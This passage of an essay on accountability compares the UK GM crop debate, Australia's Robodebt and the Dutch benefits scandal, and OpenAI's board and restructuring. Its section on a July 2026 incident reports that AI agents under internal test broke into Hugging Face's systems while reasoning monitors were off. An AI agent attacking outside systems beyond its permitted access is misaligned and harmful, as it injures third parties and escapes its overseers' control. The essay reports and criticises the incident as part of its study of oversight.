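| Recruited groups | Organisers chose a cross-section of people not already involved | 77 people | Open-minded at first but cautious; more hostile after learning more |
| Survey | Interviewers filled quotas matching the population | 1,363 people | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither |

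The questionnaire percentages come from GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a campaign group's copy of the press reports. They differ from the survey's figures by about as much as self-selection would produce. If 36% of the population are opponents, and they are twice as likely as everyone else to send in a form, they will send 53% of the forms. Collecting more forms would not reduce this error, because it comes from who replies. The survey and the questionnaire asked slightly different questions, so it is partly luck that this 53% is so close to the questionnaire's 54%.

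Recruiting people avoids most of this bias but brings other problems. The organisers did not draw the 77 participants by lot, and even if they had, chance alone could easily have put a percentage wrong by 11 points. The participants grew more hostile as they learned more, a finding Times Higher Education put in the headline of its article *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). But that finding depends on what they were learning, and they were collecting newspaper cuttings and web pages at the height of a national row.

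The survey also showed that opposition was less firm than the forms suggested. Although 85% of people thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, 56% thought GM crops could help developing countries. A government could have learned a good deal from these answers about what the public would accept, and on what conditions.

### What the debate changed

Rowe and colleagues found that participants enjoyed the national meetings and generally thought the organisers fair, but many complained that almost everyone in the room opposed GM food, so they had nobody to argue with. The organisers had too little time and began the first workshop before circulating a final list of objectives. The evaluators also concluded that the debate had only a minor influence on policy, although Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues report that the government had pledged to take the public's views into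 account.

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced the decision to the Commons on 9 March 2004. Based on the wildlife trials, Britain would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape but agree in principle to one kind of maize for animal feed, under conditions. In the debate (Hansard, 2004), John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, asked what the point of consulting had been when 90% of the public were opposed. He was treating the people who sent in forms as the public, a mistake that the recruited groups and the survey should have prevented. Beckett replied that the advisers had never meant the exercise to be a referendum.

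She was right about that, but she did not show how the public's views had affected the choice of crops. Andrew George, a Liberal Democrat, objected that MPs could debate the matter only after the decision had been made. A Commons committee had unanimously recommended against the maize, and Whittingdale complained that the cabinet had approved it a day before that recommendation appeared.

The maize was never grown commercially. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reports that Bayer, which owned the maize, gave it up on 31 March, complaining about the government's constraints. Supermarkets had already stopped using GM ingredients in their own-brand products because customers did not want them. Opponents of GM crops therefore got the result they wanted, though shoppers' preferences and Bayer's business calculations probably did more to bring it about than the 36,553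 forms.

### Gene-edited crops

Since then the argument has moved to gene editing, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. When ministers consulted in 2021 on relaxing the GM rules for such plants, nearly nine in ten of the individuals who replied wanted to keep the rules. Parliament relaxed them for England anyway in 2023, and the detailed regulations took effect on 13 November 2025. Morrison Foerster's *UK Finalizes Precision Breeding Rules for Plants* explains that the relaxed rules cover "precision-bred" plants, whose genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept the older law.

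In June 2026, Osborne Clarke's *Food law* (2026) reported that the High Court had found the food and animal feed part of the English rules unlawful. According to CITP's *EU's greenlight on the new gene editing regulation*, the court found that the rules require no labels once a product enters the supply chain. Labels mattered a great deal in the 1990s because they let people who distrusted the technology avoid it.

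Britain and the European Union agreed a food and farming deal on 20 November 2026. According to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026), EU rules on gene-edited plants will apply in Great Britain from 17 July 2028, and the English system will end on 17 October 2029. British voters no longer elect anyone to the European Parliament, which helps to write the EU rules. The president of the National Farmers' Union told FarmingUK that the deal's success would depend partly on the government's ability to influence future EU law.

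### Why the outcomes differed

The lack of labelling on GM soya seems more important than the timing of the public debate. Shoppers who disliked GM soya could not tell which biscuits to avoid, so they could not refuse it the way a couple can decline mitochondrial donation. Many people blame timing because GM food was on sale seven years before the debate, but IVF clinics had been treating patients for even longer when the HFEA opened in 1991, and people still accepted IVF.

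Who visibly gains also matters. Everyone could see what Louise Brown's parents had got from IVF, while the government's study found that existing GM crops offered British farmers only small and limited benefits. GM medicines support this explanation. Beckett told MPs that a million people depended on insulin from modified organisms, and hardly anyone campaigned against it. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies keep those organisms in sealed tanks, while farmers would have planted the crops outdoors.

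A sympathetic beneficiary is not enough, however. American families have as much to gain from mitochondrial donation as British ones, but since late 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for it. Britain had a standing authority that could examine the technique for years and then promise to supervise each case. After the organisers of "GM Nation?" delivered their report, no similar authority existed to make ministers explain why they had departed from it. The biotechnology commission could only advise, and the government closed it in 2005. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of people agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food, which suggests that a body like the HFEA would have been popular.

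Distrust after BSE probably hurt GM crops badly, since the same ministry had said beef was safe. People went on accepting the HFEA's decisions throughout those years, so the distrust did not spread to everything the government regulated. This is another argument for an authority with its own record, though a new food regulator in 1997 would have needed years to build one.

The votes in Parliament are harder to assess. They gave opponents of embryo research a fair chance to win and made it difficult to claim that the decision was rigged. But a vote would not necessarily have made GM maize acceptable. Given the Commons committee's view of it, MPs might well have rejected it, and Britain would have reached the same result in a more accountable way.

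### Did openness produce consent?

Some critics think the HFEA's process served to obtain permission for what scientists already wanted to do. The sociologist Michael Mulkay showed in *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997) how effectively supporters of research had organised before the 1990 vote. Opponents complained that scientists had started calling the embryo a "pre-embryo" for its first 14 days to make the research sound less troubling. In 2014, the Department of Health similarly adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only nuclear DNA. This allowed ministers to say that mitochondrial donation was not genetic modification, although Robert Winston, a fertility specialist who supported the treatment, said that of course it was.

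Critics also complain that ministers set aside hostile responses. This complaint is weaker, because those responses came from people who chose to reply, and anyone who discounts the GM crop forms for that reason should discount these too. The HFEA was right to give more weight to its survey and workshops. But people in the workshops were judging a description that the authority had written, and recruiting a good cross-section of people does not correct a slanted description.

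Defenders reply that the public could block a practice and sometimes did. In 2003, after a consultation in which more than 80% of those surveyed opposed letting parents choose a baby's sex for social reasons, the HFEA advised against allowing it, and Parliament later wrote the ban into law. This shows that the authority listens, though few scientists had much to gain from sex selection. Scientists tended to get their way when they wanted something badly. In 2006 the government proposed to ban research on embryos mixing human and animal material, but scientists and patients' charities protested, and in 2008 MPs voted to allow it.

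The critics are therefore right that scientists had more influence than anyone else over what Parliament considered and in what terms, but that does not make the consent false. Opponents could make their case and had a real chance of defeating the research, as the 1985 vote showed, and most MPs found the case for treating sick families more convincing. The 2014 definition is the hardest part to defend, because it redefined words so that an unwelcome description no longer applied. The 14-day limit will test the system harder than any of these cases, since scientists now have much to gain from moving it and only Parliament can do so.

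## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

A welfare ministry seldom needs approval from anyone outside the government to automate its decisions, whereas a British clinic needs permission from an independent authority to try a new embryo technique. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. In the same period, the Dutch tax authority drove thousands of families into debt by reclaiming childcare benefit, and it chose whom to check partly with a risk model that used nationality. Both countries took about five years to stop these practices, despite having independent judges, ombudsmen and regular elections.

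### How averaging creates a debt

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds income figures reported by employers, which may cover a whole year. Robodebt divided such a figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight (all sums are in Australian dollars) for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefit, so she owes nothing. But Robodebt takes the $26,000 her employer reports for the year and divides it by 26, which gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar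 earned above $100. Robodebt therefore calculates that she should have received only $100 a fortnight. It claims back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850, and may add a 10% penalty.

The error would not occur if the employer gave the exact dates she had worked, but employers only had to give the tax year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, adds that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

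The Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Its staff examined about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details before claiming any money back. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The official inquiry's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), records that staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Those who didn't were given a debt based on averages, so the department could have predicted that most people would get such a debt.

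The government hoped to save $1.7 billion over five years from the budget package that included Robodebt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) wrote that the government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion and collected about $751 million of it from about 381,000 people. He also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

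Information Age's *Public servants knew Robodebt was dodgy* quotes 2014 advice from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation. Before Robodebt began, they warned that a debt raised under the proposed scheme "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law, and Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that officials should develop it with that in mind.

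Within two weeks, the proposal for the cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It left out averaging and falsely claimed that how the department assessed income would not change. This kept the question from Parliament, which would have had to approve a retrospective change to benefits that people had already received and spent.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same number as the files it had once reviewed in a year. By Christmas the newspapers were carrying many stories about people with plainly wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister in December to explain what was wrong with averaging. The government attacked its critics in the media and continued the scheme.

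The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging without citing any statute or case. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, officials handed it over but falsely told him that they had since changed the scheme to address it. He did not question the legality of averaging in his April report, which found that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers then quoted him against everyone who complained, so his inquiry made the scheme harder to challenge for two years.

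People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's remarks, the law professor Terry Carney made the first of five rulings against the scheme on 8 March 2017, and the later inquiry counted at least 424 tribunal cases on averaging. The Department of Human Services corrected each claimant's debt but kept averaging for everyone else. It never appealed against Carney's rulings. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal would have put them before a higher tier of the tribunal and made them public. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch says nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, though that hardly excuses missing hundreds on the same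 point.

Two Federal Court test cases brought by publicly funded lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid ended the practice. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that in the first, the department dropped a $40,000 debt against Madeleine Masterton and so avoided a judgment on averaging. The second, for Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019 with a settlement and a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. By then the government's most senior legal adviser had told it the same thing. The minister stopped raising debts based on averages alone that month, five years after the first legal warning.

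### Money for the victims, few penalties for officials

A class action began on the day of the minister's announcement. In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts, and it later paid about $112 million more. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved that payment and called the affair "a shameful chapter". He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

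He did not yet have the evidence. In May 2022 a Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), called for a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel testimony. Labor won that month's election and set one up. The commission's report in July 2023 described years of concealment, and the claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen their case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Beach approved the payment in June 2026 and let the claimants add a claim of misfeasance in public office, alleging that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers.

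Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants registered. After $35 million goes to the company that financed the lawsuit, the settlement averages roughly $3,500 per claimant. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. Some of the debts dated from benefits paid in 2010.

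Officials have suffered much less. SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that twelve current and former public servants broke their code of conduct 97 times. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 and another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people, including Morrison, and did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the commission can force people to testify, but prosecutors cannot then use that testimony against them. This arrangement helped Australia get a fuller account of what happened, but it meant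 giving up the chance to punish people for it.

### Full repayment for small mistakes

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, usually in advance. If parents could not prove that they had paid their own share in full, the authority demanded the entire year's benefit back.

A family with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive a benefit of €9,000 and have to pay the other €1,000 themselves. If they could prove they had paid only €900, a proportionate rule would recalculate the benefit as 90% of €9,900, and they would repay €90. The Dutch tax authority demanded all €9,000. It also refused instalment plans to parents whom it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld full repayment for years, then ruled in October 2019 that the law had never required it.

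Automation played a smaller part in the Netherlands than in Australia. From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. These checks were ruinous because of a rule that people had written and defended. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no explanation of a high score, so they could not tell whether nationality had caused it. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

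Officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents at once. In 2014, suspecting fraud, they stopped payments to about 300 parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, many of whom had a second nationality. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency, took up the parents' cases and found that the authority was withholding documents. In 2017 the national ombudsman judged the authority's conduct unfair and recommended compensation, as did Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, in an internal memo, but neither recommendation led to payment. The memo became public only in 2020.

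Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents, and from 2018 journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published accounts from the parents and officials. Omtzigt's questions embarrassed his own party, which was in government. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for writing a harsh law and judges for upholding it. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021.

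Bill Shorten (2021), an Australian Labor politician who campaigned against Robodebt, contrasted the Dutch government's resignation with Australia, where no minister had lost a job. The contrast is fair, but it makes Dutch accountability look stronger than it was. The government resigned two months before an election that was already due, Rutte's party won the most seats, and he remained prime minister until 2024.

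The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. About 69,000 people had applied by the time applications closed at the start of 2024, and officials have recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many were still waiting in 2026 for a decision on larger losses, such as a home or a business. Palmen became the minister responsible for the compensation in January 2025, nearly eight years after her memo.

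### Where the forums failed

| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own lawyers | Warned in 2014; officials kept the warning from the cabinet | Warned in 2017; the memo stayed hidden until 2020 |
| Ombudsman | Misled in 2017; his report helped the government | Found unfair treatment in 2017; the authority paid no compensation |
| Judges | Tribunal rejected averaging from 2017, but in unpublished rulings | Highest court upheld full repayment until October 2019 |
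| Voters | Re-elected the government in May 2019 | Put the same party first in 2017 and 2021 |
| Who ended it | Legal aid lawyers, with two court cases in 2019 | The parents' lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament |

Both welfare systems were formally accountable, but in practice the Australian Ombudsman relied on the department for truthful answers to its questions, and the tribunal could decide only one case at a time. The department could lose hundreds of appeals without changing its policy because each loss affected only one debt. Most people never appealed. The Federal Court differed mainly because its judgments are public and bind the rest of the government.

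Elections did little to stop either scheme. Australians re-elected the government in May 2019, after more than two years of news coverage of Robodebt. People vote on many issues at once, and most voters were not on benefits. The 2022 election came two and a half years after the scheme had ended, but it did matter, because the new government had a strong incentive to expose what the old one had done.

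### Would claimants have found the fault?

No welfare organisation outside the government helped design Robodebt. Anyone who had lived on irregular shifts could probably have seen within a few minutes what was wrong with averaging income. ACOSS described the fault accurately within three months of the full launch and could presumably have done so in 2015.

The department's lawyers had found the fault in Robodebt's income averaging in 2014, and it was national news by January 2017. The government still carried on for nearly three years, so an advisory meeting with claimants might have changed very little. Such a meeting would have helped most by making officials describe averaging openly before the cabinet approved the plan. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting the main welfare organisations before any change to the benefits system. It also recommended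 that every budget proposal include the legal advice on whether it needed new legislation. The second recommendation seems more likely to have stopped Robodebt.

Dutch parents could have warned that receipts go missing and that people misunderstand forms, but they could not have found the nationality variable, because a parent who knows only her own case cannot see how a model treats other people. Parents asking for leniency in 2013 would also have faced hostility, because Parliament began demanding tougher action that year, after journalists exposed a gang that claimed Dutch benefits for Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands.

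As MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports described in 2025, Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, and tested it for bias. The city's advisory council of claimants and their advocates opposed the whole idea, but the city went ahead with a trial. In the trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, and the city dropped it. Testing for bias could not settle the claimants' question of whether Amsterdam should treat applicants as suspects at all, but the trial revealed a fault they had no means of detecting.

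### Registers, impact assessments and explanations

A right to an explanation looks like the cheapest of the proposed remedies. The department did not explain in its Robodebt notices how it had calculated the debt. One sentence stating that it had divided the year's income by 26 would have let many people see the mistake and gather the right payslips. European data protection law already gives people some such rights when an important decision is fully automated, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must cover the method actually used, in a form the person can understand. Such a right would help less with a model like the Dutch one, where the parent received a demand from an official and did not know that a score had led to it.

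Impact assessments require an agency to examine the likely harm of a system before using it. Canada has required them since 2020 for automated decisions by federal departments, which must answer a long questionnaire and publish the result. Departments have published only a few dozen, while Canada's first federal AI register, released in late 2025, lists more than 400 systems. Many of those systems make no decisions about individuals, so the gap is weaker evidence of non-compliance than it seems. The greater weakness is that agencies assess themselves. The officials who told the Australian cabinet that Robodebt needed no legislation would presumably have given the same answer in an impact assessment.

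The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending, counted 433 AI systems in 70 government organisations and found that only about 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. In 2022 the court had examined nine government algorithms in detail and found that six failed basic requirements. Auditors who can demand the files appear to find problems that voluntary registration misses.

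The royal commission wanted Australia to have an auditor of that kind for automated decisions, along with a single law on automation and published rules for each system. In LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Monash University lawyer Joel Townsend argues for a tough body that would investigate such systems itself, because individual appeals cannot hold them to account. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australia has carried out the recommendations on budget papers and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. The law on automation has taken longer. In March 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in her statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

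The EU's AI Act has the strongest rules on paper. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide who gets public benefits or who must repay them. Public bodies that use these systems must assess the effect on people's rights beforehand, keep a human in charge and register the system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month. The law also postponed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards companies need were not ready. This is a good reason to give manufacturers more time, but a welfare agency can consider whether a family should lose €9,000 over a missing receipt without waiting for those standards.

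The Dutch risk model would probably count as high-risk under the Act. Robodebt's main calculation was simple division, and the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might well not apply to Robodebt at all.

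## OpenAI: a nonprofit board with power over a company

OpenAI's main check is a nonprofit board at the top of its own organisation, unlike the judges and ombudsmen, who were outside the welfare ministries whose decisions they reviewed. The board can dismiss the people who run the company and, through a committee, halt the release of a model. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

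### The original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its 2018 charter, it said its primary duty was to humanity and promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to help that rival instead. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donations could not pay for the computers needed to build AGI, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in control.

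The company capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap this high would hardly affect an ordinary success, and was meant for the possibility that AGI would make OpenAI richer than any company in history. OpenAI told investors that the mission came before profit and that they should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

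No investor had a vote, not even Microsoft, which had reportedly committed about $13 billion by 2023. The directors chose their own successors, and most held no shares. They were trustees in Grant and Keohane's sense and owed their duties to humanity, but humanity could not question or remove them.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher.

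On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, gave no examples, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company that evening.

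On Saturday a senior manager told staff that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. This left employees even less sure why the board had fired him. Investors began pressing for his return.

On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the third chief executive in three days. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

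On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024.

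### Why the board lost

The directors had voted to remove Altman, and no court ruled against them. But the staff could resign, and Microsoft owned the computers and already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. By Monday the directors had two realistic choices. If they kept Altman out, most of the staff might carry on the same work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. If they took him back, the nonprofit would at least keep formal control of a working laboratory. The staff's threat to leave worked even on people with no money at stake, because a director who cared only about humanity could reasonably prefer the second choice.

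The employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Some may also have signed because their colleagues were signing. It is hard to know how many would have moved to Microsoft, and the directors could find out only by risking the company.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had not prepared the investors or the staff, and their one-sentence explanation gave nobody a reason to side with them. Better preparation might have kept some employees' support, but it seems unlikely that a fuller public statement would have been enough. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of his evidence came from Murati. Both knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone,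 and both still signed the letter.

### An overseer that gave no reasons

Critics at the time complained that four unelected people could endanger a company worth tens of billions of dollars without explaining themselves. By Bovens's definition, they were largely right. The board was a forum for Altman, but no forum could demand the board's own reasons that weekend. State officials could investigate under charity law, but that takes months. In practice, the directors answered to the employees and to Microsoft, neither of which had any duty to humanity.

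Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said they kept their plan to dismiss him secret because he would have done everything he could to stop them. If her account is accurate, the directors had a strong reason to act, because they depended on Altman for facts, as the Australian Ombudsman had depended on the department running Robodebt. Her account is a weaker defence of their silence after the dismissal, because Altman already knew by then.

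The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out product safety concerns as a cause. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders could not compare it with Toner's account.

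Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that governments must regulate them. People could accept this whether they thought the board had too much power or too little, because the public had no influence over either side in the crisis.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, because they oversee charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024, and she and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, which it did. This is the clearest case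 of outsiders changing how OpenAI is governed. The attorneys general had far more leverage before the deal than they would have had after it, because OpenAI wanted their agreement before going ahead.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both announced in October 2025 that they would not object to OpenAI's revised restructuring plan. The company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

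| | Design of 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit board | Nonprofit board, through a special class of shares |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | 26% at first, probably less after later fundraising |
| Priority of the mission | Above profit in everything | The only consideration in safety and security |

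OpenAI's commitments to California are in a memorandum of understanding with the state's Attorney General (2025). Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation would normally have to weigh.

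This rule is strong when directors know that they are facing a safety question. But a launch date can be a commercial question or a safety question, depending on who describes it, and OpenAI has not published how it distinguishes the two. Excluding profit also does not settle what the mission requires. A director who sincerely believes that humanity gains from an early release, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals, can reach the same decision that an investor would have wanted.

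The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees decisions such as the one on Astra, can demand further safeguards or stop a release even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety actions. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract, which is not public.

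Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they oversee the company, they are largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI promised to train them every year in the duties they owe to each board. It also promised that, within a year, a second director would, like Kolter, sit only on the nonprofit's board.

The nonprofit's wealth creates another conflict. It is now the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that $167 billion is in the company's shares, so if halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the nonprofit would lose about $17 billion. By comparison, in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The directors would certainly notice such a loss, though they may not count it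 when they decide about safety.

### Who can go to court

OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit all of humanity, but almost no one can enforce it. If each of its more than eight billion beneficiaries could sue, the nonprofit's directors could face constant lawsuits, so the law leaves enforcement mainly to attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, formally represents "all of humanity" in its dealings with the nonprofit, although only the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people, can remove her.

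The only parties to the Californian memorandum are OpenAI and Attorney General Bonta, and their disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta is entitled to hear from senior managers every quarter and to receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to give up control of the company. He cannot veto the change under the memorandum, but the notice gives him time to ask a judge to block it. The first commitment in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, and the agreement emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue that the company brings. An elected official who wants OpenAI to stay in his state may hesitate to be strict with it, although the US Atomic Energy Commission had a much worse conflict of interest.

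Some private parties have narrower rights:

- A company that OpenAI's agents attack can sue for its own losses, but not to make the directors follow the mission.
- Shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. At the valuation of $852 billion that OpenAI reached in March 2026, that is about $17 billion. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.
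- A donor may be able to sue over the terms of a gift. Elon Musk, a co-founder, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of the money he gave, and his case reached trial in 2026.

The stock-exchange rule could make a difference, because OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner and a charity or pension fund could afford $2 million of shares. But most buyers will want the company to focus more on profit.

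### Two requests for delay

Musk's trial revealed more about the Safety and Security Committee than OpenAI had published. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback. The testimony appears in an assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring and is run by lawyers from two advocacy groups.

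This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, so nobody outside can judge whether these were hard decisions. If managers have not pushed back, they may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. A delay of a few weeks also does little harm to staff and investors. Blocking a flagship model for a year might lead to threats like those of November 2023, and the 2025 agreements cannot prevent employees from leaving.

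### The July break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Staff had seen warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The campaigners conclude that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Even allowing for hindsight, resuming the tests without those monitors is hard to defend given what staff already knew.

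Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier incidents. Its authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded better monitoring. But it could act only on what it knew, and staff seem to have made the decisions to continue and then to resume testing. The rule that directors must consider only the mission has the same weakness, because a decision that engineers treat as routine may never reach the directors. The power to halt a release would not have helped, since the harm came from a model still being tested.

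OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is a proper role for a safety committee, but the investigation should examine whether the committee received the warnings and what it did with them, and the committee cannot judge its own conduct impartially.

### An assessment and two deadlines

The campaigners published their assessment in September 2026, ten months after the restructuring. They reviewed OpenAI's commitments individually and found no problems with most of those they could check. Their main criticisms concern whether anyone is able to use the formal powers in practice.

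| Commitment | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors | In force; the campaigners want confirmation that it will survive a stock-market listing |
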